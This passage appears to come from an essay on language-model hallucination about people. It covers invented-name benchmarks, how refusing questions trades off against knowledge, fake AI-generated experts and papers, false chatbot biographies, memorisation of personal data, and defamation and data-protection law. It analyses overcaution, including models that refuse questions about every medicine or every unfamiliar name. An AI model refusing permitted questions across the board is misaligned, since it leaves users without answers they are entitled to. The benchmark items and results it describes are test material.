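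People are harder, because they share names and many leave no public record. Suppose 1 in 1,000 Americans has a certain first name, 1 in 2,000 has a certain surname, and the two are independent. In a population of 340 million, about 170 people should have both. For a surname with only 100 living bearers and a first name that 1 in 10,000 people have, the expected number is 0.01. The chance that no living American has that full name is then about 99% (e^−0.01), but a test with a thousand such names would still include about ten with real bearers. Counting the dead would add more. (All these frequencies are made up.)

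A designer can lower the risk that an invented name belongs to a real person by using stranger names, but models may reject those more easily. Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated more about names to which a language model assigned higher probability, and about names that were closer to the real ones they came from. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2, but had the same direction in all seven models tested. A test full of names like "entermolecule chemistry" may therefore underestimate how often models would invent a life for someone with an ordinary-looking name like "Delbert Hanswick".

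Testers can also add details to an invented name. Even if there are several Delbert Hanswicks, it is very unlikely that one of them was a machinist from Dayton who died on March 9, 2019. But those details also give the model material for a biography, so the grader would have to separate what the model repeated from what it invented.

The test still works if a few of the invented people turn out to exist. *HalluLens* defines this kind of hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and it uses nonexistent things because people outside the developer usually cannot tell what those data contain. If a real Delbert Hanswick lives in Ohio but no training text mentions him, a detailed biography of him is still ungrounded.

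### Separating caution from knowledge

A model that declines every question about an unfamiliar name gets a perfect score on these tests. The Gemma models in *HalluLens* came close to this with medicines, because they refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented. *HalluLens* also has a separate test of short questions about Wikipedia articles, which a model trained on Wikipedia should be able to answer. Considering both results together changes the ranking considerably. The last column below shows the rate of declining questions about invented things minus the rate of declining answerable questions.

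| Model | Accepted invented things | Declined answerable questions | Difference in declining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 6 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest false acceptance rate of the 13 models but ranked twelfth on the difference, because it declined nearly everything. Mistral 7B had a similarly small difference because it answered nearly everything.

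The comparison is rough because the two tests use different kinds of questions. A request to describe a species is open-ended, while a Wikipedia question may be about a detail the model never learned, and declining is then reasonable. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the same trade-off within a single test. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions.

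A paired test would measure both kinds of failure by asking the same question about a real but obscure person and an invented one. To keep the names equally familiar, the researchers could invent names by swapping surnames among the real people, then check that the new names don't appear in the training data. The real people's facts should appear there at least once, since otherwise the model couldn't have learned them. Both checks require searching the training data, which limits the test to models whose data is public, such as the OLMo family.

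Suppose three models each answer a question about a birthplace for 100 pairs, with these made-up results:

| Model | Invented person: names a town | Real person: correct | Real person: wrong | Real person: declines | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 100 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always answers | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 5 | 35 | 5 | 60 | 33 |

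A pair counts as right if the model gives the real person's birthplace correctly and declines to give one for the invented person, so only a model that answers selectively does well. A model that always declines would rank highest on a test with only invented people, and one that always answers would rank highest on a test that counted only correct answers.

Declining questions at random doesn't help much either. If the second model answered each question with probability q, regardless of the name, it would get 40 × q × (1 − q) pairs right on average, which is at most 10, when q is one half. It got 33 pairs right, which suggests that it can distinguish people it has learned about from people it hasn't.

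The questions must also make clear that the user wants facts about a real person. In situation B the user has asked for an invented person, and *HalluLens* acknowledges that inventing facts is appropriate in fiction. "Write an obituary for Delbert Hanswick" is a poor test question because it could come from his family or from someone who wants a sample. The paired test could instead add a third prompt that says Hanswick is fictional and asks for a sample obituary. Declining this prompt would be a failure, so the model that always declines would fail all 100 times.

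No version of the test can help a real person who is absent from the training data. Without a search or notes from the user, the model cannot distinguish that person from an invented one, so "I don't know" is the right answer for both.

### A real person or a fictional record

The real half of each pair needs correct answers, and one way to get them is to ask the person. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked models for his own biography and marked the errors. His abstract mentions 29 models, but the full results list 33. Thirteen made no errors, Grok 4 made nine, and GPT-OSS 20B made at least ten.

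This method lets Monperrus refute claims that no public source covers. For example, Grok 4 attributed an interest in photography to him. An evidence search would probably have marked this unverifiable, but Monperrus knows he has no such interest. He also has no known namesakes, so the models were unlikely to be describing someone else.

However, although he describes himself as not widely known, he has a doctorate, publications and software tools that a model could learn about, unlike a private machinist. The error counts also depend on the length of the answers. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest answer and made no errors, while GPT-OSS 20B wrote the longest, which was about eight times as long.

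One Qwen model replied that no widely recognized figure had Monperrus's name. He accepted this as true but considered the missing biography a different kind of failure. The model would have received a perfect score if only errors had been counted.

The method is also hard to repeat on a large scale. The subject has to check each new answer, which is usually impossible for obituaries because the subject is dead. Monperrus tried using models as judges, and the best one matched his verdicts well (an F1 score of 0.93). But it did so only when given a list of errors he had already found, so it could not have recognized new ones. Publishing the correct answers, as he did, may also let later models learn them.

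The other way is to write the facts first. For *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 fictional actors and film directors, 200 in each of five languages. A program called Faker supplied the names, and the researchers drew most other details from lists or random number generators. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned each set of 20 facts into a biography and 20 questions with answers. Random selection made the people more varied. In a sample of 50 English-language actors, only 60% of the names were distinct when the model generated them, compared with 100% when Faker did.

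*FAME* tests unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained model. The researchers trained two small Llama models on the biographies, tried to remove some of them, and compared the results with a "gold" model that had never been trained on those biographies. Monica Hughes's record lists her birth date as March 21, 1987. When asked for the date, the gold model answered July 26, 1984. A model that had undergone one unlearning method answered January 18, 1987, and a model that had undergone another replied that it was not well versed in the subject.

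Savelli and colleagues treat the second wrong birthday as a sign of successful unlearning because the gold model also gives a wrong answer. They treat the admission of ignorance as a sign that the model was once trained on data about the person. An invented birthday can therefore count as a success in *FAME* but would be a failure in *HalluLens*. These standards are compatible because unlearning research tests whether a model behaves as though it had never received the data, and models often make up facts they never received.

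The gold model's answer is weak evidence about commercial assistants. It was fine-tuned on questions with definite answers, which probably trained it to answer every question. The fictional actor also shares the name Monica Hughes with a real Canadian writer of science fiction for young readers. The birthday in the answer is wrong only because the question is understood to be about the actor.

Even so, the design would suit a paired test well. The researchers could teach a model about a random half of the fictional people, then ask it about all of them. The two halves would differ only by chance, and every question about the first half would have a known correct answer. The training would need to include examples of declining to answer, and the grader would have to count the model's refusals. However, facts learned in a short course of fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned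 in pretraining from one old newspaper notice.

### Guessing rates on questions with answers

The most recent figures on guessing come from a test with no invented subjects. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Each has one short correct answer, taken from an authoritative source. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The models have no search tool and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident.

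A grading model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a correct one, not the share of all its answers that were wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and corrected others. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the organization's description of its methods. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the lowest rate on this version is 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate on the older version had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures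 aren't directly comparable with the newer ones because the questions have changed.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. It did not get 21% of questions right, so its hallucination rate must be roughly 12/21, or 57%. A hypothetical model that answers 10% correctly, gets 18% wrong and declines the rest gives more wrong answers but has a rate of only 20%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, but it presumably knows far less than Claude Fable 5.2 and declines most questions.

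Questions about invented people have no correct or partially correct answers, so the formula would reduce to i / (i + a), which is the false acceptance rate in *HalluLens*. But GPT-6 Astra's 51% does not mean that it would invent a life for Hanswick 51% of the time. Each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed, and many of these probably concern things it has only partly learned. A model may guess more often about a partly familiar name than about a completely unfamiliar one. The test also instructs models to answer only when confident, unlike an ordinary question about a man in an obituary.

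## When invented biography mixes with the record of real people

The web now contains invented people with job titles and publications. Unlike a test designer who made up the people in her test, someone searching the web doesn't know which people are invented. Chatbots also generate false biographies of real people.

### Names that models keep reusing

Language models often reuse names for the people they invent. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested nine versions of Claude with 30 prompts asking for a single fictional expert, such as a neuroscientist for a short story, 30 asking for a pair and 30 asking for a trio. They gave the same prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and some of them to a range of GPT models. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's single-expert responses, and Aris Thorne in 93% of Gemini's. The most common name in the GPT models' responses was Elara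 Voss, which appeared in up to 23%.

Every prompt asked for fiction, so these are examples of situation B, and no single response was a mistake. The samples are also small. The 66% is 20 responses out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Newer Claude models mostly used the name less. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 6% of responses and Opus 4.7 in 10%. Brzozowski and Chung infer that the developer deliberately suppressed it, but other changes in training could have had the same effect, and Opus 4.5 still used it in 30% of responses.

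They also argue that Claude's names come in sets, with Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appearing together far more often than they would by chance. The evidence for Sonnet 4 is thin. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its responses to the pair prompts and Chen in 30%, so both would appear in 18% by chance, compared with the 23% observed. Across all nine Claude models, though, the pair appeared in 26 of 270 responses, about twice as often as expected by chance.

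The same names now appear on websites that present them as belonging to real experts. One site about volcanoes lists Vasquez and Chen as its experts and credits Vasquez with three months on the rim of Nyiragongo. Real people have these names too. For each case they document, Brzozowski and Chung looked for someone with the stated name, field and employer. They found nobody, but they can't rule out that a few of the names belong to real researchers.

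Brzozowski and Chung's largest set of examples comes from Zenodo, a repository that CERN operates. Zenodo gives each upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that scholarly databases can collect automatically. They searched it for two journal titles and found 1,655 records listed as published in journals with no entry in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Websites with those titles exist, but one of them lists a registration number that belongs to a real Chinese journal. The records give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but server timestamps show that 99% of them were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the search did not use her name. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records.

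Records like these make a search result less valuable as evidence. Suppose somebody posts the Hanswick obituary on a memorial site. A grader who later searches for him will find a page that supports all ten private claims, including the one about the choir. The earlier formula for a search that finds nothing assumed that sources never mention false claims. Without that assumption, let f be the probability that a source mentions the claim if it is false. As before, p is the claim's probability before the search, and c is the chance that the source mentions a true claim. After a match, the probability that the claim is true is

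pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

With p at 0.5 and c at 0.02, a match raises the probability to 99% if f is 0.0002. If f is also 0.02, the match leaves it at 50%, and the search was a waste of time. (These figures are made up.)

Fact-checkers usually want two independent sources, but a second matching page may add little evidence that a person exists. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 28 of 30 responses, so two unconnected website owners could easily publish the same invented expert. A later model might also train on both pages and treat the name as familiar.

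Some invented people are still easy to catch. In June 2026, Josh Richman reported on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page that in two months the site News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The foundation knows who works for it, so it could refute the quotations at once. One of the experts was called Sarah Chen, a name that several Claude models also produced in Brzozowski and Chung's tests.

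Courts have similarly complete records. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* describes an appeal brief containing witnesses and police testimony that, according to New Mexico's highest court, ChatGPT had made up. The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026) reports that the lawyer had used the program to summarize the trial and that the court held him in contempt. A full trial transcript shows whether a witness testified, but there is no comparable record for checking the details of a machinist's life.

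### Real people with invented lives

The Filipino journalist Artemio Engracia Jr. recounts in *When AI goes berserk, be prepared to die* that DeepSeek gave him three different false biographies. When he first asked who he was, it described him as a labor leader who was shot dead in Quezon City on July 4, 2005. When he asked for sources, it listed news reports that do not exist, including one from the Philippine Daily Inquirer, where he had worked for 31 years. Two days later it described him as a labor lawyer who had died in 2018, and later that day as the living founder of the bus company Victory Liner, which would make him more than 100 years old. When he finally asked about "Jun Engracia, the journalist", DeepSeek replied that Philippine media history contained no widely known journalist of that name.

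These claims differ in who can refute them. Anyone who meets Engracia can see that he is alive. The company's history refutes the claim about Victory Liner, because another man founded it. Newspapers would have reported the murder of a well-known labor leader, so the lack of coverage is good evidence against it. But an AI answer from months earlier described him as an abstract painter, and no archive records that he can't draw a straight line, so he has to refute that claim himself.

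Marriages are often in this last group. Al-Sibai reports in *If You Ask AI Who You’re Married To* that Gemini named a husband for her, although she is unmarried. The name belonged to a Syrian painter who was born in 1935 and seems to have died in the 1980s, so his dates are enough to disprove the claim. One of the chatbots she tried gave a colleague of hers a fake husband called Bill, a claim that dates cannot disprove. The United States has no single register of marriages, so failing to find a record of the marriage does not prove that it never happened. The colleague knows whether the claim is true, and friends and relatives presumably do too.

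Some of the false answers had a recognizable origin. ChatGPT repeatedly described the author Rax King as married to "Levon Honkers", a joke from her online display name. It also wrote a biography of a contributor named Joe Wilkins, describing him as a professor with a memoir, several poetry collections and two children. Al-Sibai calls the biography fake, but an American poet named Joe Wilkins does teach at a university and has published a memoir and several collections. The biography may have been largely accurate but about the wrong man. If so, a search for evidence would support its claims, and only someone who knew which Joe Wilkins the user meant could find the error. Claude mostly declined to answer Al-Sibai's questions.

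Other errors follow the usual form of a biography. A columnist for Prospect asked an early version of ChatGPT for his own biography many times, and it kept adding a master's degree from Harvard or a doctorate from MIT, although he has only a bachelor's degree. When his friends asked for theirs, it gave nearly all of them a spouse and two children, including some who were single. Hanswick also has a spouse and two children. A few of the biographies ended with an untimely death, which the columnist attributes to how many biographies are obituaries. Consistency checks would tend to miss these errors because they recur.

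### Details added to obituaries and memoirs

A request for an obituary implies that somebody has died. Greg Skordas, a radio host, asked his wife to request his obituary from a chatbot, and it offered condolences for her loss, according to Deseret News (2025).

When the death is real, many of the details a model adds are too vague to be wrong. ITC.ua describes an obituary tool that expanded the word "thoughtful" into countless acts of kindness and a deep understanding of human nature. Other details are factual claims, such as that the death was peaceful, which even the family may not know if nobody was in the room. *The hottest new ChatGPT trend is disturbingly morbid* repeats a Washington Post report in which an anonymous funeral-home employee said of such a phrase, "We don't know that it was a peaceful death".

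According to Marketplace, Donna Guthrie asked ChatGPT only for a starting point for her own obituary, and her case is little evidence of how accurate such drafts are. The best measurement comes from *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026), which examines a book of 366 short first-person entries that Renze had drafted about her own life with several OpenAI models. The models' documented inputs were a template, two sample entries containing personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records.

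An AI auditor then compared the main scene of each entry with two memoirs, Renze's published writing and talks, and other records. Renze ruled on four points herself. Later she had two newer models write entries for 60 of the same days, and other AI raters judged these entries without knowing which model wrote them. One of the two newer models also wrote a version using excerpts from her records, with instructions to include only what the excerpts supported and to say when it did not know.

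| Entries | Confirmed | Real setting, invented scene | No basis found | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 366 original entries, first audit | 12 | 227 | 108 | 19 |
| 60 original entries, later blind rating | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| 60 by GPT-5.4, same inputs | 0 | 1 | 59 | 0 |
| 60 by Claude Sonnet 5, same inputs | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 |
| 60 by GPT-5.4, with excerpts from her records | 10 | 26 | 24 | 0 |

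In the first audit, 96.7% of the scenes failed verification, but only 5.2% contradicted the records. These included children Renze does not have and an ocean voyage she never made. She says the other 335 failures are unproven and may include real events that nobody wrote down. She could probably say from memory whether most of them happened, and she suggests a blinded human check as the next step.

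A high failure rate is unsurprising, since the instructions asked for personal anecdotes but supplied almost no personal facts. The last row is more informative about situation D. GPT-5.4 was given relevant excerpts and told to stay within them, but it wrote a confirmed scene on only 10 of 60 days. A family that supplies notes can therefore still expect additions, though probably at a lower rate, because an obituary leaves less room for them than an anecdote of several hundred words.

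Renze's main interpretation is that models place invented scenes among real employers and cities, which she calls grounded drift. The evidence for this is mixed. She said the account would fail if most of the unverified scenes had no basis, and in the later blind rating of the original entries, 43 of 60 fell into that category. The raters agreed well on whether a scene was confirmed (95% and 98.3% in two checks) but much less on the type of failure. One entry mentioned working 80-hour weeks at Evernote, where she did work. Some raters counted Evernote as a real setting, but another marked the scene as having no basis because they saw no support for the 80 hours.

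Additions are easier to see with the method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, in which the model writes a placeholder wherever it uses a supplied fact and a program fills in the value. For the philosopher Herbert Spencer, the model wrote the name of the birthplace field and the program inserted "Derby". The model's own words included a remark that Spencer's agnosticism shaped his perspective on life. A relative reading an obituary written this way could trace each inserted value to the notes and concentrate on the model's own words. If the notes about Hanswick had no field for a choir, claim 9 would appear in those words, and the relative would know to check it.

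Relatives may not check the details closely. *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that chatbot versions of the dead feel real more because of emotional fit than perfect accuracy. Renze also cites laboratory work in which chatbots amplified false memories during witness interviews. After a few readings, one of Hanswick's children might sincerely remember the choir.

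### Obituaries copied from training data

An obituary that looks invented may also be real. If a model reproduces a private man's death notice from its training data, most of the text's claims are probably true. The text is also about him, because his family's use of his name led to the output. A grader who can't find the notice would mark all its claims unverifiable.

Whether this happens depends on how often the notice appeared in training and on what the user types. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested both by inserting biographies into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Some biographies came from court cases, and others followed a template with nine attributes, such as birthplace, birthday and university. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each biography to insert, from none to 256. The biographies with no copies show how often a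 model guesses attributes correctly.

When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, the version of the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered missing details with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt included most of the other facts. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. Training on five times as much text weakened the memory of biographies with the same number of copies. Models also forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

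A family may publish the same obituary in a newspaper and on a funeral home's site, and other sites may copy it, but developers remove many duplicates from training data. If only one or two copies remain in a very large training set, a model given only the person's name is unlikely to reproduce the obituary and more likely to invent a life. Someone who pastes in the first half of the obituary has a better chance of getting the real second half.

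Estimates of the risk vary. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from training data. Given the text just before each one, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest Pythia model reproduced 2.7%. Such tests may exaggerate memorization if the prompt gives the answer away, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also notes. For example, anyone who sees a name and an employer can often guess the work email address. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), a small multilingual model reproduced few addresses and phone numbers in any language, and did so mostly when the prompt contained strong cues.

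*Position* (2025) goes further and argues that the danger of exact copying from pretraining data is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Most private obituaries probably appeared that rarely. Models do copy text they have memorized well, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a popular novel has far more copies than a private obituary.

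Models can also reveal real details without copying text exactly. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews research finding that information can remain recoverable after a developer prevents exact reproduction, and that the amount of text a model recites does not necessarily predict what it will reveal in answer to ordinary questions. Output can also mix real and invented details. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) shows GPT-2 XL producing memorized email addresses in the middle of unrelated text about sports, along with addresses that were not in its training data. A model could similarly give an invented machinist a real woman's name and home town.

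Even the developer may be unable to tell which details are real. A complaint to European regulators about OpenAI led to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). According to the record, OpenAI explained that its training data are not linked to identities and have no index of people. The company could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of a person, and most obituaries do not include an email address.

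### How the law identifies a person

In defamation law, a statement must be about the person who sues. American courts, including the Supreme Court in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), say it must be "of and concerning" the plaintiff. A publisher may be liable even if it didn't intend to refer to that person. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had printed a humorous sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones and said that it had invented him. A real barrister named Artemus Jones sued, friends of his testified that they had taken the sketch to be about him, and the House of Lords upheld his damages. When a name matched a real person's by coincidence, English law at that time therefore looked to how readers understood the name, whereas on Kripke's theory its reference depends on how the writer used it. A living Delbert Hanswick could make the same argument as Jones if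 the text harmed his reputation and his acquaintances thought it was about him. The claim would generally fail if he were dead, because English and American common law don't protect the reputations of the dead.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people. It does not cover the dead, but an obituary also names survivors, so false statements about Carol and Dennis might fall under it if they are real. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and organizations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

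The privacy group noyb (2025) relied on this article in a complaint to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it generated an answer in which he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. No such crime took place, but his home town and number of sons were correct, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. These details made the answer worse for Holmen because they would help his neighbors recognize him, even though they would raise its score on a metric that counts supported claims.

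In the complaint, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggests a fine. It acknowledges that ChatGPT has since gained web search, which may make the same answer less likely. The Irish regulator later took over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.
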